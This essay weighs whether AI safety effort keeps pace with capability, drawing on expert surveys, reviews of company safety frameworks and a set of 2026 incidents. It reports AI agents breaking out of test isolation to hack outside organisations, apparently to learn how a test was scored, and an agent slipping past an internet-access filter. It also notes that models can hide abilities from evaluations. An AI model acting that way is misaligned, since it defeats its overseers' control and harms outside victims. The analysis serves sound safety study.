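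METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times and notes that Anthropic redacted some key findings. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say by exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

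I know of no comparable estimate for safety research. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether its models could help safety researchers as much as they help develop the next models. Chen and colleagues suggest they may not, because capability research gets feedback more easily. Their agents could test an idea in half an hour, but some failures may appear only after a system has been working for days. On present evidence, I expect AI to automate safety work with a clear score at about the same time as capability work, and open-ended safety work later.

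### Risks that nobody has specified

In both experiments, people supplied the questions. Chen and colleagues chose ten familiar failures, and Kirgis and colleagues took their questions from human researchers. In 1942, Teller had to ask whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere before Bethe and Konopinski could calculate the answer. The scientists who warned about mirror life also had to notice a danger that had no benchmark. Neither experiment tested whether an AI system can notice a new danger and raise the question itself.

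The agents can come up with unusual methods, though the ones here were new remedies for known problems. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues had an AI judge reject unoriginal proposals. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. In the audits, the more original method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

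Chen and colleagues recognise that an agent has nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark. A flaw may be too minor in today's models for anyone to write a test for it, then become dangerous in a stronger model. They suggest training a model to predict the failures of each new generation of AI from those of earlier generations. Such a model could learn only from failures that people eventually noticed, so it might be least reliable at predicting failures that stay hidden.

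On Anthropic's research blog, the study has the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's own title describes the evidence better because it is limited to "well-characterized" failures. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and known failures account for half of it, automated research that removes 90% of that half would lower the total to 5.5%. Eliminating the known failures entirely would still leave a 5% chance, unless some of the remedies also worked on other failures.

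## What surveys, audits and incidents say about whether the checking is enough

AI researchers are useful to ask how much attention AI's risks get, because they know the technology and most of them do not work on those risks. AI Impacts has asked them four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied. After AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

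### What AI researchers want

In the latest survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more AI safety research. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* is the source of the table's earlier figures. The 2023 survey, reported by Katja Grace and her colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), also found broad support for more safety research. The last two columns show when respondents thought machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

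| Survey | Want more safety research | 50% date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 49% | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 69% | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | broad agreement | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 72% | 2042 | 18 |

The 2022 respondents judged whether society should give safety research more priority than it did then, so their answers depend on how much research there already was. According to published totals, the number of people working on AI safety nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025. If researchers' view of the right amount of safety research had stayed the same, fewer of them should have asked for more. Either the amount they thought was right grew about as fast as the field, or they had little idea how big the field was. The second explanation is quite likely, since estimates of the field's size differ by a factor of two or more.

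The dates matter for the last step of Sinick's argument, that the extra effort will come early enough. Over eight years, researchers' estimate of the time left fell by 27 years. But these forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, respondents gave a 50% chance by 2098, 56 years later than their date for every task.

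A low response rate could also distort the results. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader pointed out that only 15% had answered the 2023 survey, and suspected that researchers who were not worried about AI had not bothered to open it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies to doubts of this kind that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its method is. A short calculation shows how large the bias would have to be. If people who want more safety research were twice as likely to answer the 2024 survey as everyone else, their true share would be

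(72/2) / (72/2 + 28) = 56%.

The true share would be as low as half only if they were about 2.6 times as likely as others to respond. That is possible, but it would be a strong bias.

It is less clear which risks the majority want more research on, since a researcher could want more safety research because of deepfakes without thinking about extinction. The 2023 survey was about research aimed at minimising risks from AI systems, which covers far more than catastrophe. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate survey of over 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern.

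People can also want more safety research without wanting AI development to slow down. When asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. If the same people answered this question and the one about safety research, at least 38% took this position.

### How likely they think disaster is

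AI Impacts also asked for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. A few more people choosing 10% could have caused the whole increase, because people tend to answer in round numbers and AI Impacts had noticed in 2022 that the median was close to the boundary between 5% and 10%. The average, which does not jump in this way, rose from 16.2% to 18.3%.

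The 2023 result led to headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, to which Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected. The 5% figure should be read with care because the question included permanent loss of power as well as death, and because the researchers hardly agreed. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of their 2023 answers ran from 0% to 70%. Equally qualified people differ so much that nobody can have measured the risk.

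Julian Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, asked 241 AI models the same question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement adds very little evidence. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

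AI Impacts' sample probably includes too few researchers from frontier developers, which now publish less at the venues it used. In September 2026, one such researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing recklessly to build systems they could not fully control. L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Both spoke up because they were alarmed, so their views do not show what a typical colleague thinks.

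Paul Christiano's opinion is more informative because he was among the optimists of 2013. He had expected people to practise on easier control problems before facing harder ones. He now sees "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very ...", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

### How much more, and how much risk

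"More" could mean going from 6% of a research budget to 7%. Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors asked for much more than that when they proposed a third in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024). If the 6% of research compute that Anthropic reported for safety is a fair guide to its whole budget, the company could reach a third in two ways. It could move resources, which would cut all other research by 29%. Or it could leave the other research alone and expand safety work from 6 units to 47, nearly eightfold, because

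47 / (47 + 94) = 1/3.

The second way would probably run into the shortage of mentors and managers long before it ran out of money.

A third is only a policy goal, so a company spending 20% could be doing enough and one spending 40% too little. Judging whether the effort is enough requires comparing the remaining risk with an acceptable limit.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gathered estimates from 272 experts. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. According to IDM's summary, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Under many systems of risk management, a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable.

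The experts then estimated the same risks assuming that society takes cost-effective precautions. Every risk fell, which implies that society currently takes too few precautions. But five risks stayed above 10%, including dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power. On these estimates, society could take every cost-effective precaution and still not do enough by that standard, as in Sinick's 99% example.

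However, the study's definition of catastrophe is much milder than extinction. It includes any loss above $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. In an earlier forecasting tournament, the estimated chance of extinction from AI this century was about 3%. The five remaining risks include environmental harm, inequality and unemployment. An expert may think a large loss from these is likely without believing that anybody will lose control of an AI system.

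*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports a survey of national security professionals. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. That majority includes people who think the risk is exactly as high as they would accept. The respondents were former senior officials and retired generals and admirals, who have more reason than most to value that leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey.

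### The case that ordinary caution is enough

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They think it may transform society, but over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt.

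Their argument depends on the difference between inventing a method and using it. They expect both the benefits and the risks of AI to come mainly from use, which spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Most of the roughly 50 systems they examined for predicting how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because letting them learn by trial and error on the road would have caused crashes. Regulators also respond when new dangers appear. For example, regulators introduced new automatic halts in trading after the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

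Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that people will spend a growing share of their work controlling AI. Sinick describes the same rising ratio but gives a different reason for it. In his account, capable people choose to check because the danger is important, while in Narayanan and Kapoor's, checking is what remains for people to do once machines do the rest. On their account, the share of human hours spent on checking could become very large while each AI system gets less human attention than before, because there would be so many systems.

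One of their own examples shows how ordinary caution can fail. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had done well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. It partly relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of what it detected was what doctors already knew. The tool reached patients before anyone found the flaw, even though medicine is a careful and heavily regulated field.

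Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to estimate the probability of others, which limits what their argument can show about catastrophe. Even if they are right that AI will most likely behave like earlier technologies, there could still be a 5% chance that it won't. They prefer to protect against risks through resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover, and they fear that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Resilience is a good defence against fraud, accidents and market crashes, but not against extinction, which would leave no one to recover.

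### What company safety plans leave out

Frontier developers publish documents that explain when they would add safeguards or stop. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer of MIRI reviewed five of these, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They focused on Anthropic's and DeepMind's, which they thought were the strongest. Because they worked from the published texts, they could judge what the companies had promised in public but not how carefully staff did the work.

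A typical framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. The company tests its model and applies stronger safeguards if the model reaches a threshold. Collman and his co-authors object that the tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. A model may fail to show an ability because the testers asked in the wrong way, or because it has learned to hide what it can do.

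An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and the test would detect it four times in five. If the model passes, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

(20% × 20%) / (20% × 20% + 80%) = 4.8%.

If the model sometimes hides the ability and the test detects it only 40% of the time, the figure is 13%. A framework that treats a pass as proof of safety counts both figures as zero.

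The reviewers' second complaint is that the companies list risks instead of estimating their total. None of the five frameworks stated how much remaining risk would be acceptable or provided for putting a probability on anything. Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive AI might be dangerous, but left it out of its commitments because nobody understood it well enough. Yet ignorance about a danger is no reason to leave it out of a total. The Delphi estimates show how a list can mislead. Even with precautions, five of the 24 risks stayed above 10% and the other 19 above 5%. If the risks overlapped as much as possible, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be only a little over 10%. If they were independent, it would be at least

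1 − 0.9^5 × 0.95^19 = 78%.

The MIRI writers argue that even if any number for the chance of a disaster nobody has seen would be a guess, publishing it would let others criticise it. The collider reviews support this, as Kent caught the physicists' mistakes because they had published their limits. Collman and colleagues suspect that companies avoid such numbers because honest ones would frighten investors and politicians, but the documents alone cannot prove that motive.

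The three reviewers already believed that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, and they invited companies that disagreed to publish their estimates. Some of their criticisms are out of date because the companies have since rewritten their frameworks. One change made matters worse by the reviewers' standard. They had noticed that Anthropic had deleted a promise to plan its finances for a pause in training. In February 2026 the company also dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in the racing model behaves the same way, since the size of its lead determines how many safety precautions it can take.

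### The incidents of 2026

Five months later, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability and should have had no contact with the outside world. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

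Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article reports that the OpenAI researchers running the test did not know about the break-in. People alone could not have followed it, probably because there were too many messages. At one message a minute, a person would need 29 working weeks to read 70,000, and the attack lasted three days.

Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) describes break-ins by three of Anthropic's models. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

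| Incident | When it happened | How it came to light | Protection beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | Isolation that did not hold |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | A test environment that staff had set up wrongly |
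| OpenAI agent gets past an internet restriction | 20 September | OpenAI stopped the training run and reported it by 25 September | A filter that the agent got around |

The table includes different kinds of delay. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the July attack to trace it to its own agents, and by then the victim had already disclosed the attack. Anthropic's earliest incident was at least three months old when the company disclosed it, but the company may have known about it for part of that time. The September case looks better because OpenAI itself stopped the run and reported it within five days.

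All of these agents did their damage during testing or training, before they had been released to the public in a product. This fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise mainly when people put AI to use. Hospitals and courts may adopt new systems slowly, but that doesn't contain a model inside the company developing it. But the victims recovered and regulators had time to react, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of a normal technology.

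The July break-ins also show a problem with measuring risk checking in hours. Developers test hacking ability to find out whether a model is dangerous, so the staff who ran these tests were checking for risk, and their tests did harm. Doubling the hours spent on tests with the same faults would have meant more break-ins. An hour spent making sure the test environment was closed would have helped far more than another hour of testing, but both would add the same amount to a simple count.

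### Whether alarm led to effort

Sinick predicted that a danger would attract effort once people knew about it and took it seriously. Few dangers have become prominent as suddenly as this one did in the summer of 2026, so the months that followed are a useful test.

| Response | When | Done or promised |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training of its latest models for two weeks | August | Done |
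| OpenAI delays its largest planned training run of that kind | Until 28 August | Done, then restarted |
| Anthropic halts outside hacking tests and pauses riskier training for several weeks | August | Done |
| Anthropic and OpenAI agree to let outside evaluators work inside the company | September | Promised |
| OpenAI pauses other training and tool use for its most capable models | September | Done, until it has more safeguards |
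| OpenAI shelves the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model | September | Done |

The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). They show that companies in a race will stop for a while even when it means a real sacrifice, which the simplest version of the racing model would not predict. Anthropic had weakened its written promise to pause six months earlier, so the promise was a poor guide to what the company would do.

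A pause in building, however, adds no checking by itself, and a short one barely raises the share of work spent on checking. Suppose a company has 100 checkers and 900 builders, and all the builders stop work for two weeks. Over the year, the builders' hours fall by about 4%, and the share of hours spent on checking rises from 10% to 10.4%. OpenAI stopped only some of its training in August, so the effect was probably smaller unless it also moved people into checking. Anthropic's halt to outside hacking tests temporarily reduced one kind of checking, which was sensible because the tests themselves had become dangerous.

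The clearest transfer of skilled work was at Anthropic, which moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That is nearly four times the 40 safety staff in the 2025 headcount, and about 2.8% of the 5,300 people it employed at the end of September. Not all of this work is risk checking. Security engineers may stop a thief from stealing a dangerous model or an agent from escaping, but reliability work often means keeping a paid service running. Still, the move redirected hundreds of hours of skilled work a day, as Sinick expected.

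The companies responded more to harm than to opinion. By December 2024, most of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey wanted more safety research, and half of those who estimated the risk of disaster put it at 10% or higher. Neither finding led to anything like the August pauses, which came within weeks of the Hugging Face attack and before Coxon's resignation set off the wider public alarm. The models were also becoming more capable during these months, so the companies might have slowed down anyway. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics, quoted by Insider.gr, thinks safety is becoming a more direct constraint on the development of leading models.

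One promise came after the public alarm. On 12 September, days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and for independent evaluators inside the companies. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to having such evaluators whatever others did, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. The evaluators could find out what the MIRI writers could not, including how often tests miss a dangerous ability and whether test environments are really closed. Their value depends on who chooses them, what they are allowed to see, and whether they can publish bad news. As OpenAI's 20% compute pledge shows, a promise should not be counted as effort before the work has begun.

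A company cannot withdraw from an audit law, such as the one in Illinois, when a competitor catches up. A law can also hold all developers to the same requirements, so that none loses its lead by being careful. But it still needs auditors who understand the models, and they would come from the same small group of people that the developers want to hire. If Bond and Glode's model of bankers and regulators applies, auditors will be hardest to find during a boom.

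There is little sign yet that the summer changed what AI researchers in general want. In early October, the news site Cybernews polled 103 of them, and nearly 40% wanted the most advanced AI to develop more slowly, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Two years earlier, 34% preferred a slower pace in AI Impacts' survey. The difference could be chance, since a poll of 103 people has a margin of error of nine or ten points in either direction. The two surveys also used different questions and different groups of respondents.

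### Correction before or after harm

An optimist can read these events as a system correcting itself. The failures were limited, people found them, and the companies paused training, moved staff and invited outsiders in. Sinick would recognise this pattern, as would Narayanan and Kapoor. A pessimist can accept these facts and point out that most of the correction came after somebody had suffered a break-in. Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% in the Time essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*.

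The difference between the two readings depends on how many lessons developers have to learn from failures and how likely each failure is to be permanent. Suppose developers need a certain number of serious incidents to learn how to keep AI under control, and each incident has the same independent chance of being one humanity cannot recover from. The table gives the chance that humanity recovers from all of them.

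| Chance that an incident is irreversible | Ten incidents needed | Five incidents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 95% |
| 5% | 60% | 77% |
| 10% | 35% | 59% |

Learning from incidents works fairly well if they are almost always recoverable. But if one in ten is unrecoverable, even a system that learns something from every failure will probably not survive ten of them. Checking in advance helps by moving a company from the middle column to the right-hand one, because a company that learns a lesson in a well-sealed test, or by thinking, does not have to learn it from an accident.

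The chance will actually vary from case to case. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from able to threaten humanity, so for them it was practically zero. If dangerous abilities grow gradually, developers may learn most of their lessons while failures still do little damage, as Christiano expected in 2013. The events of 2026 partly support his view, since frightening but limited failures did come first. Dai worried that methods that work on weaker systems would stop working on stronger ones, and incidents with today's systems can't rule that out.

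In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test that should have been isolated, and the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI had traced it. In September, after two months of intense attention to this kind of failure, another agent got past a restriction, but OpenAI caught it and stopped the run. The company had become better at noticing escapes but had not yet learned to prevent them. Noticing quickly may be enough for an ordinary accident, but when a system could do irreversible damage in a few days, prevention has to work the first time.

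The best evidence for the optimists is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, and OpenAI shelved the release, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Checking changed a decision worth a great deal of money before any customer could use the model. But cancelling a release protects only people outside the company. The July and September failures happened in models still inside the companies, where a shelved model can keep running.
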